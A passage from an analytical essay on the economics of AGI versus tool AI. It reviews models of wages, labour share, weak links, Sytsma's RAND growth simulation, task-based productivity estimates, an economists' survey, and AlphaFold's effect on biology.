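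Thompson and colleagues raise a related objection to the assumption of constant returns to scale, which means that doubling compute and labour doubles output. A shortage of rare minerals could prevent that, and so could changes in what people buy as they become richer. They spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education, and some of what they value may require a human. For example, people pay to watch humans struggle in athletics, so a machine that runs faster than any sprinter doesn't replace it. If people spent a growing part of their income on such things, labour's share might not vanish.

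But the discussants show that machines can drive growth without doing every task, as long as the tasks they do can expand output without limit while the other tasks stay fixed. A system that fell short of AGI could therefore still make growth independent of human work, which complicates the case for drawing the line exactly at AGI.

Their last objection is that the model assumes compute will keep growing. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms can compensate, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But if progress in both hardware and algorithms slows, machines may remain too expensive for many jobs they can do. The transition would then be long, and the model's end state would be a poor guide to people's wages during it.

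### Whether the difficult tasks run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a bleaker conclusion from similar assumptions. They divide jobs into elementary tasks and rank the tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to perform them. As technology advances, machines can do more complex tasks.

New occupations don't protect workers in this model, because they only recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading, judging the result and deciding whether to try again. If machines can do all of those, they can do prompt engineering as soon as the occupation appears. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that new expert tasks will restore labour's share of income as they did in the twentieth century.

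How wages change depends on how many very complex tasks there are. The human brain has finite processing power, so there may be a limit to the complexity of what people do. If so, machines would reach that limit and wages would collapse, however much people saved and invested. Alternatively, there may always be harder tasks that only people can do. In that case, wages depend on a race between automation, which displaces workers, and investment, which raises the value of human work by supplying more machines for people to work alongside.

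The speed of automation decides the race. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages grow more slowly. Above 18 per cent they collapse. They simulate four cases, taking the 5 and 20 years from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive:

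| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

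Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, so workers who looked only at the trend would have no warning of a fall. Wages then drop by about 85 per cent as that share rises from 83 to 91 per cent.

The two papers differ mainly in their starting point, which is why this result seems to contradict the proof that workers can't lose. After the collapse in Korinek and Suh's basic model, people earn what they would have earned with no automation. They lose the gains from partial automation, as the repairers did when their wage fell from $200 to $100. Workers do worse when the model includes a scarce input. If minerals account for a tenth of the economy, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage holds back investment while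 automation continues.

Both authors consider that society might choose to keep some work human. If enough jobs, such as priest and judge, stay reserved for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation on the way to AGI could also bring workers significant gains, though the economy would give up a growing share of its output. These results support the claim that restraint can protect wages, but they count against the claim that it costs little.

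### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think people will always have something to sell, however good AI becomes. They rely on David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, in which two countries gain from trading even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. The efficient country can't do everything at once, so it does best to concentrate on what it does *relatively* well and buy the rest. The economics blogger Noah Smith popularised applying this theory to AI. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) called comparative advantage "very subtle, but incredibly powerful". When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had claimed only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible.

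Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist. An AI system might be able to talk to patients and weigh up their treatment, but the same compute could diagnose thousands of other scans, so it makes sense to have the radiologist talk to patients.

The most the hospital will pay the radiologist for conversation depends on what a chip could earn doing other work. Suppose a chip needs two hours to match one hour of the radiologist's conversation. If the chip could earn $100 an hour reading scans, the hospital would pay the radiologist up to $200 an hour rather than divert the chip from that work. If chips become so plentiful that an hour of scan-reading earns only $2, the hospital will pay at most $4. The radiologist has a comparative advantage in conversation in both cases, so the theory guarantees that a bargain exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the radiologist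 can live on the pay.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer horses than before the car, and no law of economics required every horse to have a job. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman replies to Smith that the theory of comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that fail with strong AI.

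The picture of two countries that each specialise is one such simplification. Restrepo notes that when one country is much larger, it produces both goods and its costs determine their relative prices. The compute economy would be the large country, so people could still trade with it only at prices set by the machines' costs.

A low wage may buy a great deal if machines have made most things cheap. But people may be unable to afford things that machines can't make cheap, such as land, if they have to bid against the owners of AI. In Restrepo's model, the average wage is protected because workers could in principle go back to producing for themselves. They would need land to do that, and comparative advantage doesn't give them any.

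### Weak links

People would have a much stronger position if some necessary tasks resisted automation for good. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, because total output can be no larger than the scarcest task allows. They assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that now account for a fraction s of income, total output would be multiplied by

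(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by about 18 per cent. These results are sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.75, infinitely productive cognitive work would more than triple output.

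The history of computers supports a low value. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. Firms use far more computing than they did, but it has become so cheap that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

Long-run wages and output depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks but can never do the rest, such as running a kindergarten class or comforting a patient with dementia at night. Output would be about 3.6 times higher if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3. It could then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. Capital's share of income would fall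 toward zero, and nearly all income would go to workers. If machines could do every task, growth would explode and capital's share would rise to 100 per cent.

Weak links support the case for tools by explaining how human work could remain valuable even with very powerful tools. But they also undermine it, because AGI could by definition do the tasks that limit output. Weak links therefore don't show that AGI would add little in the long run. They support the case for tools more strongly over the next few decades. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the paths with and without full automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the existing trend. If instead the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and machines can do every task, incomes become infinite around 2060.

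They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 per cent of subsequent productivity growth would have been lost. Tool AI would have to keep taking over new tasks to avoid a similar loss. The exact figure is uncertain, because the paper is preliminary and uses ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated and when. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss drops to 57 per cent.

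*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about growth to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects faster automation, with annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in his fastest scenario. Past data can show that weak links slowed earlier technologies, but not how long they would hold back machines designed to do whatever people do.

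### Three things that replacement can mean

People who warn that AGI would replace workers may mean that wages would fall, that workers would get a smaller share of income, or that workers would lose bargaining power. One of these harms can occur without the others.

Whether wages fall depends on what they are compared with. In the models above, full automation can leave workers better paid than they were before any automation but worse paid than they were with good tools. Wages are most likely to fall below both levels if people also have to compete with machines for land or minerals.

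A smaller labour share is a much firmer prediction once machines can do all the necessary work. It would mainly harm people who own nothing but their labour. If everybody held a stake in the compute, or governments shared out the income from it, people could become richer while earning a tiny part of their income from work.

Workers' bargaining power depends on what happens when they stop working. In the 100-worker economy, a strike by all workers halts production as long as machines can only calculate, even though workers receive just half of the income. Once machines can also do repairs, the same strike reduces output by a fifth with 1,600 units of compute and by 4 per cent with 9,600. The wage is $100 in both cases, but the threat to stop work is much weaker. Restrepo makes a similar point about the value of work. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas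 after AGI "we would not be missed".

*Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* connects the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios to a wider loss of human influence. That loss of influence could also undo the gains that competitive models predict. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AGI firms might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the full value of what they produce. Sharing out the income from compute would not solve this, because those in control could later cut the payments, as Brynjolfsson warned.

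Tools protect people's bargaining power only if they leave people some work that the economy can't do without. A tool that did both calculation and repair would leave them no such work.

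## Growth with assistive tools compared with growth with autonomous agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the non-profit research organisation RAND Corporation, directly tests Premise 1, that tool AI would yield most of the gains. The study simulated a rich economy from 2025 to 2045, once with AI that only assists people and once with AI that can replace them. By 2045, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, was on average 3.55 times as high with agents as with tools.

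The premise is badly wrong if this is a fair measure of the growth lost by building tools instead of autonomous agents. It may not be, because a few runs with explosive growth account for much of the average, and tools play a very small role in the model.

### Two versions of one economy

Output Y depends on capital K, human labour L and technology A. The two economies differ in what counts as labour:

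With tools: Y = K^a × (A × L)^(1 − a)

With agents: Y = K^a × (A × (L + w × N))^(1 − a)

Here a is capital's share of income (Sytsma sets it at 0.35), N is the number of agents, and w is the number of workers that one agent can replace. In the first economy, AI can't do anybody's job, so it can raise output only by improving A. In the second, agents add to the workforce. If they do as much work as all the people combined, output rises by 57 per cent with the same capital, and doubles once capital has doubled too.

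The number of agents grows with compute:

N = x × C

C is the stock of computing hardware and x is the number of agents that one unit of it can run. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Sytsma also lets x rise as the price falls, to represent agents that build and improve other agents. With this effect, a dollar of hardware runs about 36 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025 at the weakest setting, and about 660 times as many at the strongest. The human population grows by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year.

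Technology improves through research:

yearly change in A = λ × R^b × A^φ

R is research effort, and λ is a constant set so that technology grows by 0.9 per cent in 2025. Sytsma sets b to 1, so twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. With tools, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + t, where t is the boost a tool gives each researcher. With agents, R is the number of human researchers plus r times the number of AI researchers.

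The sign of φ needs care. It is positive in the printed equation, which means that existing knowledge helps researchers to add more. Sytsma explains it the other way round. He writes that a positive φ makes ideas harder to find, and that φ = 0 gives Paul Romer's original growth model, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. Both statements fit a slightly different equation:

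growth rate of A = λ × R × A^(−φ)

The printed equation is probably a mistake, but it makes little difference at Sytsma's value of 0.45. Dividing it by A gives a growth rate that falls with A^0.55, while the growth rate in the intended equation falls with A^0.45. Without AI, technology grows by about 1.1 per cent a year on average under either version, the figure Sytsma reports.

The size of φ matters more. Sytsma takes 0.45 from a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, but *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) takes 3.1 from the same study as the estimate for the whole economy. Part of the difference comes from units, because Sytsma's A multiplies only labour. In his units, 3.1 becomes about 2. Permanently doubling research effort would eventually make technology 1.4 times as good if φ is 2, and 4.7 times as good if it is 0.45. Sytsma's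 choice therefore makes extra research improve technology far more than the economy-wide estimate implies, which favours agents because they can multiply the number of researchers.

Sytsma grades his parameters by the evidence behind them. Those that describe agents get the lowest grades:

| Parameter | Value or range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income (a) | 0.35 | Well-established |
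| Rising difficulty of research (φ) | 0.45 | Moderately grounded |
| Boost that a tool gives a researcher (t) | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of GDP spent on computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers that one agent can replace (w) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers that one agent can replace (r) | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of compute (x) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
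| First year in which agents can copy themselves | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Strength of the self-copying effect | 0.1 to 1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

### A few explosive runs

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from these ranges. In the table below, the last column compounds his median growth rates over 20 years:

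| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI | GDP in 2045 at median growth (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | 143 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 149 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 246 |

At the median, tools add about a twentieth of what agents add. That is a poor result for Premise 1, but it is also much less dramatic than the average ratio of 3.55. The median growth rates give

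(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

so the agent economy ends up about 65 per cent larger than the tool economy. Even the mean growth rates give a ratio of only about 2.1. The average of the ratios is higher because growth explodes in a few runs, some of which leave the agent economy several orders of magnitude larger. A single run in 1,000 with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to the mean.

A planner who wanted to maximise expected output would still care about the mean if the random draws reflected how likely each value was. Sytsma doesn't claim that they do. He chose wide ranges because nobody has the data to narrow them, so the explosive runs show what the most generous guesses imply but are little help in estimating the chance of explosive growth.

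Sytsma's summaries of his study give different figures for the relative size of the agent economy. It is "nearly four times larger" in the preface and web summary, about three times in the report's summary and conclusion, and 3.6 times in the list of key findings. The figures vary more for economies in which agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers. Their advantage in yearly growth by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points in the introduction, 25 or more in the key findings, and more than 30 in the results.

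Sytsma interprets this last group of economies as evidence of a threshold. Economies in which agents are less than a quarter of the research workforce gain little, so he suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. That would count against any compromise between tools and agents, but much of the threshold comes from measuring agents as a share. If the number of human researchers stays the same, the research workforce grows 1.8-fold as agents go from 10 to 50 per cent of it, and fivefold as they go from 50 to 90 per cent. In the runs with the highest shares, compute also tends to support the most agents, and these agents work in production as well as in research.

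The number of agents per unit of compute predicts the gap between the two economies better than any other parameter. Sytsma starts from an estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. His unit of compute is the work a machine of that speed does in a day, so an agent as efficient as a brain, working 5.7 hours a day, would need about a quarter of a unit. Yet his range is 100 to 100,000 units per agent, and he doesn't explain the difference. The higher estimates of the brain's speed that Restrepo cites would imply between 2.4 and 240 units per agent. Sytsma may therefore have understated the number of agents an economy could run, and this parameter could easily be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

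The tools-only economy grows faster than the agent economy in about 2 per cent of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents that are inefficient and short of compute. His equations also slow the agent economy by omitting the boost that tools give its human researchers, although he writes elsewhere that researchers use AI tools in both economies. An economy that can use agents can also use tools, so it should grow at least as fast unless the agents do harm, which the model rules out. These runs are therefore not evidence that a tools-only economy could grow faster.

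### What tools would have to offer in return

Sytsma also calculates how valuable the other benefits of tools would have to be to make up for the lost output. He imagines a planner who chooses between the two economies and discounts future output by 8 per cent a year. A planner who hardly minds risk would need the tool economy to produce 23 per cent more to find it equally attractive, while a highly risk-averse planner would need 10 per cent more.

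In present value, these boosts are worth 2.8 and 1.2 times GDP in 2025. Restricting AI to tools is therefore the better choice if benefits outside the model, such as safety or political stability, are worth at least that much. For risk-averse planners, smaller outside benefits would be enough, because they give less weight to the runs with explosive growth. Discounting also shrinks the gap, since the agent economy typically takes 10 to 15 years to become clearly larger than the tool economy, and a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents.

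Sytsma calls this threshold "relatively modest". He puts 1.2 times US GDP at about $32 trillion, which he considers a small price for preventing human extinction. The threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045. These figures don't show how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the sacrifice. Charles Jones has modelled that trade-off directly.

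The second break-even value is the value of having agents that can copy themselves one year sooner. In the median run, this is worth about 60 per cent of 2025 GDP, or 5 per cent for each month. The value ranges from 20 per cent at the fifth percentile to 380 per cent at the ninety-fifth. Sytsma warns that this is not a reason to hurry, since rushing could compromise the safety work on which the good outcome depends.

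The calculation also overstates what agents contribute. It moves the economy's whole path forward by a year, including ordinary growth that would not come any sooner if agents did. In an economy with no AI and growth of 1.8 per cent a year, the same formula would give a value of 15 to 22 per cent of GDP, depending on the starting date. Roughly 30 per cent of the median value therefore comes from ordinary growth.

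### Which way the assumptions push

In this model, tools raise output only by helping researchers, who make up 0.5 per cent of the workforce in 2025 and about 0.7 per cent in 2045. The model leaves out tools that help other workers, such as a roofer's nail gun or software for nurses and accountants. A tool that made every researcher 50 per cent more productive would raise technology growth from 0.9 to 1.35 per cent a year. Because technology multiplies only labour, this would add about 0.3 percentage points to output growth at first, and less as research became harder.

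If tools had a role in production and made the average worker 20 per cent more productive by 2045, and capital kept pace, the tool economy would grow about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. At the median growth rates, the agent economy's lead would then shrink from 65 to about 38 per cent. It would shrink somewhat less if people in the agent economy used the same tools.

The tools' boost to research also stays fixed for the full 20 years of each run, even though the price of compute falls by a factor of 26 and the number of agents grows as a result. The tools don't automate any new tasks either, a restriction that Jones and Tonetti estimate would eliminate most of an economy's productivity growth. Each of these assumptions makes tools look worse, and Sytsma's tool economy is therefore much more restrictive than the one Aguirre defends.

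Treating agents as perfect substitutes for people makes agents look better, because one more agent is then always as useful as w more workers, however many agents there already are. Sytsma accepts that growth in the agent economy would be "significantly lower" if some weak links still required a person. He also cites studies finding that people and current AI systems are complements, and he considers this more consistent with his tool economy.

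Assuming that agents are safe also raises their estimated benefits, because no run includes an accident, a forced shutdown or a costly safeguard. Sytsma makes this assumption deliberately, to estimate the benefits separately from the risks, which readers can then subtract using his break-even values. He also leaves out mass unemployment, political resistance and electricity shortages. Some runs contain thousands of times as many agents as people, and the model includes no check on whether power stations could supply them.

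A few modeling choices lower the estimated growth with agents. The model stops in 2045, which leaves out the years when their lead would be greatest. It also barely allows AI to change how research works, so it can't represent agents that make discoveries much easier. Because of these choices and the large amount of compute each agent needs, 3.55 is not a strict upper limit.

The gap in GDP is also a poor measure of what workers would lose by choosing tools. In the agent economy, "labour" still receives 65 per cent of income, but that share includes what agents earn for their owners. Suppose output became 3.55 times as high solely because there were more agents. A human hour would earn exactly what it earned before if capital grew in proportion, and about half as much if capital didn't grow at all. Pay would be higher if agents also improved technology.

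### Estimates built up from tasks

Other economists start with the tasks that AI can do and add up the savings. Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first released in May 2024, uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each. The working-paper version estimates a gain of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's corresponding estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 per cent.

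As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, Acemoglu's estimate is low because only a limited share of tasks can be automated profitably. Most of the evidence on savings also came from tasks that are easy for AI, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on studies available in early 2024. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and doubted longer forecasts of AI's effect on research.

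Sytsma points out that the extra growth in his tool economy, 0.2 percentage points a year, is close to Acemoglu's estimate. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Acemoglu counts savings on existing tasks, whereas Sytsma's tools only help researchers. If both are right about the part they measure, the gains should be added.

The formula is very sensitive to the saving per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments with newer language models and projects a productivity gain of 20 per cent over a decade. It multiplies the share of tasks affected (19.9 per cent) by a productivity boost of 175 per cent and labour's 57 per cent share of costs. But a boost of 175 per cent means that a worker does a task 2.75 times as fast, which cuts the task's labour cost by 64 per cent. Using that saving, the formula gives about 7 per cent, which is still more than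 ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply similar accounting to much larger changes. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that develops the Claude models, published the paper in September 2026. It contains three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without probabilities. For small changes,

rise in TFP = labour share × share of tasks that AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

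In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. The last factor, 0.45, is the gain per task expressed as a logarithm, and it means that AI makes the work 57 per cent more productive.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
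| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, total income from work is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI. The median answers produced results close to the middle scenario.

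The formula gives the same rise in TFP whether AI automates a task or helps a person do it, as long as the gain per task is the same. GDP still rises more with automation, because the economy then builds more machines to do the work. The paper's equations therefore allow a second comparison between tools and agents, which Korinek and colleagues don't report.

With full employment, the extreme scenario would put GDP in 2030 about 43 per cent above the path without AI, and the average wage about 6.5 per cent above it. If AI assisted people with all of the same work instead of automating most of it, and made the work just as productive, GDP would be only about 21 per cent higher than without AI, but the average wage would be about 19 per cent higher.

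This result holds only if tools are as productive as agents on each task. Korinek and colleagues assume that the technology determines which tasks AI automates and which it assists. Under that assumption, a rule against automation would lose the gains from nine-tenths of AI's work, and GDP would be only about 2 per cent higher. Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on how much of an agent's productivity remains when a person stays in charge, which growth models have to assume.

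The two models also differ in how they treat research. Korinek and colleagues use Bloom's figure of 3.1 for the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and in their model AI increases research mainly by making the economy richer. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent above its path without AI. Nearly all the gains come from production, where Sytsma's tools have no direct effect. Korinek and colleagues regard the effect they find as a lower bound because they leave out some feedback between research and automation. Their projections also stop at 2030, and better ideas take decades to have their full effect.

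Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, models how growth feeds back into AI development in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Investment in chips and research produces more effective compute, which allows machines to do more tasks and to do them on a larger scale. Output rises, and part of it pays for more compute. GATE derives the speed of automation from investment, whereas Korinek and colleagues choose it. Users can vary how easily machines and people replace each other, and add a fixed resource such as land that limits growth.

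GATE has no setting for choosing between tools and agents, though a user could approximate a limit on AI by raising the amount of compute that full automation requires. The standard version assumes a benevolent planner who foresees the returns to AI and invests accordingly. This assumption probably speeds up projected growth, because real investors face more uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to moderate investment and automation. Leaving out technological progress unrelated to AI slows projected growth.

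Whether AI and people are substitutes or complements explains only part of the difference between these estimates. Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as complements, yet growth in their extreme scenario reaches 15.4 per cent in 2030, compared with an average of 5.8 per cent in Sytsma's agent economy. Their rate is so high because they assume that AI will perform nearly half of today's cognitive work by then. The speed at which AI takes over work matters most for growth over a few years, but over decades it matters more whether some tasks still need people and whether machines can keep improving technology.

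### What economists expect

Most economists expect much less growth than Sytsma's agent economy produces. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. They gave a 47 per cent chance to a moderate scenario that included semi-autonomous research laboratories.

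The median economist predicted growth of 2.5 per cent a year on current expectations and 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. The extra percentage point would make the economy about 21 per cent larger after 20 years, compared with the 65 per cent implied by Sytsma's medians. The economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent.

Their reasons resemble the criticisms of Sytsma's model. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Others pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity, or to the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Those who predicted the fastest growth expected it to come mainly from scientific breakthroughs.

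In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or ten million jobs, to AI. They predicted that the richest tenth of Americans would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by that year.

If they are right, even AI close to AGI would add far less to growth than Sytsma's average suggests, which strengthens the case for tools. However, the survey doesn't show how much a tools-only rule would reduce growth, because the economists' forecasts already include a good deal of autonomous AI.

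## Scientific and medical progress without autonomous researchers

Growth models rely on assumptions about how much a tool helps a scientist, but biology offers a real case. Researchers have had an exceptionally good tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, since 2021. It only predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. People decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions, so it is a tool by any definition. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that medical researchers will use powerful tools "to enormous gain". If he is right, some of the gain from AlphaFold should be visible by now.

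### What AlphaFold changed

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. The shape determines what the protein does in a cell and where a drug might attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that laboratories have solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the genetic sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

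In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures from their amino acid sequences alone, with nearly the accuracy of an experiment. Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions in a free database in July 2021 and later expanded it to more than 200 million. AlphaFold's creators won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

Hill and Stein find that laboratories have continued to publish experimental protein structures at almost the same rate, even with AlphaFold's predictions available. Many now use a prediction as a starting point when they interpret their own measurements. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (NBER, 2026) reports that this practice rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no similar solved structure. So far AlphaFold has complemented structural biologists, even though it performs the task that defined their field. Hill and Stein warn that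 this may partly reflect habit, since tenured experts may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

Before AlphaFold, only 8 per cent of some 570,000 well-documented proteins had an experimental structure. Its predictions mainly gave biologists new information about the others. Hill and Stein measured the effect on the rest of biology by comparing research on the two groups. Papers on proteins without an earlier structure increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on proteins that had one, and by more than 35 per cent by 2024.

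This is good evidence that a tool changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that they discovered more. If they wrote 100 papers on each group of proteins and then switched ten papers from the old group to the new one, the ratio of new-group to old-group papers would rise by 22 per cent without any extra papers. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also presents evidence of a change in direction.

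Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report larger effects on the people who used AlphaFold. Researchers who built on it submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article. The Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study, which Google DeepMind commissioned and supported.

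An increase of nearly half among AlphaFold users is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless the busiest laboratories were the ones that adopted it. Hill and Stein cite research that found this pattern. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce the problem, but matching can't remove every difference between people who adopt a new method and people who don't.

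Neither study finds that AlphaFold has shortened drug development. Hill and Stein think it is too early to look for new medicines, or even clinical trials, so they counted tests of whether a small molecule binds to a given protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. Three years after the release, they found no increase in tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed, though the data are noisy and drug companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein's explanation is that AlphaFold predicts structures quickly, but biologists still need time to establish what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease before running these tests.

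AlphaFold also depended on an unusual supply of data. At $100,000 each, 130,000 experimental structures represent about $13 billion of laboratory work. The Innovation Growth Lab says this kind of tool suits problems that hold up a whole field, have many possible solutions and come with data to train on. Narrow tools offer less to a field without such data, and an AI system that could work out which data to collect would have a larger advantage there.

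Evidence from outside biology deserves particular caution. In 2024 a widely cited preprint reported that AI had helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. In 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Why faster thinking may save little time

The drug result illustrates a more general argument about bottlenecks. If a stage takes up a fraction s of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, then

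new time = old time × (1 − s + s / k)

Imagine a drug that takes ten years to reach patients. In this stylised example, analysis and design take two years, laboratory experiments three, clinical trials four and approval one. A tool makes analysis and design ten times as fast. An autonomous agent does the same and also runs the experiments. The table gives the time in years:

| | Design | Experiments | Trials | Approval | Total |
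|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Tool speeds up design tenfold | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Agent speeds up design and experiments tenfold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Agent speeds up design tenfold, experiments twofold | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 |

The tool saves 1.8 years, and even an infinitely fast tool would save only two. The agent saves 4.5 years, and its whole advantage over the tool comes from running the experiments. That advantage shrinks if the speed of the experiments is limited by biological processes in cells and laboratory animals. If the agent can only double that speed, for example by working through the night, it saves 3.3 years. A scientist directing a robotic laboratory might save nearly as much.

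On these numbers, AGI could not bring the total below five years without changing how doctors test drugs or how regulators approve them. Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer without AGI, but these bottlenecks support his case because they limit how much longer.

However, the formula describes the time one successful project takes and leaves out the failures. Suppose a country can run 100 trials a year and ten of them lead to a useful drug. If AI only makes design cheaper, more candidates wait for trials and the country still gets ten drugs. If AI picks candidates so well that 20 succeed, the country gets twice as many drugs, although each one takes as long as before. AGI might be much better than an expert with good tools at choosing what to test, but that depends on how much anyone can work out about a drug before giving it to patients, which the bottleneck argument doesn't address.

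### Mathematics, where thinking is the slow step

The strongest evidence for autonomous research in 2026 comes from mathematics, where autonomous AI should have the clearest advantage because mathematicians don't have to wait for results from cells or patients.

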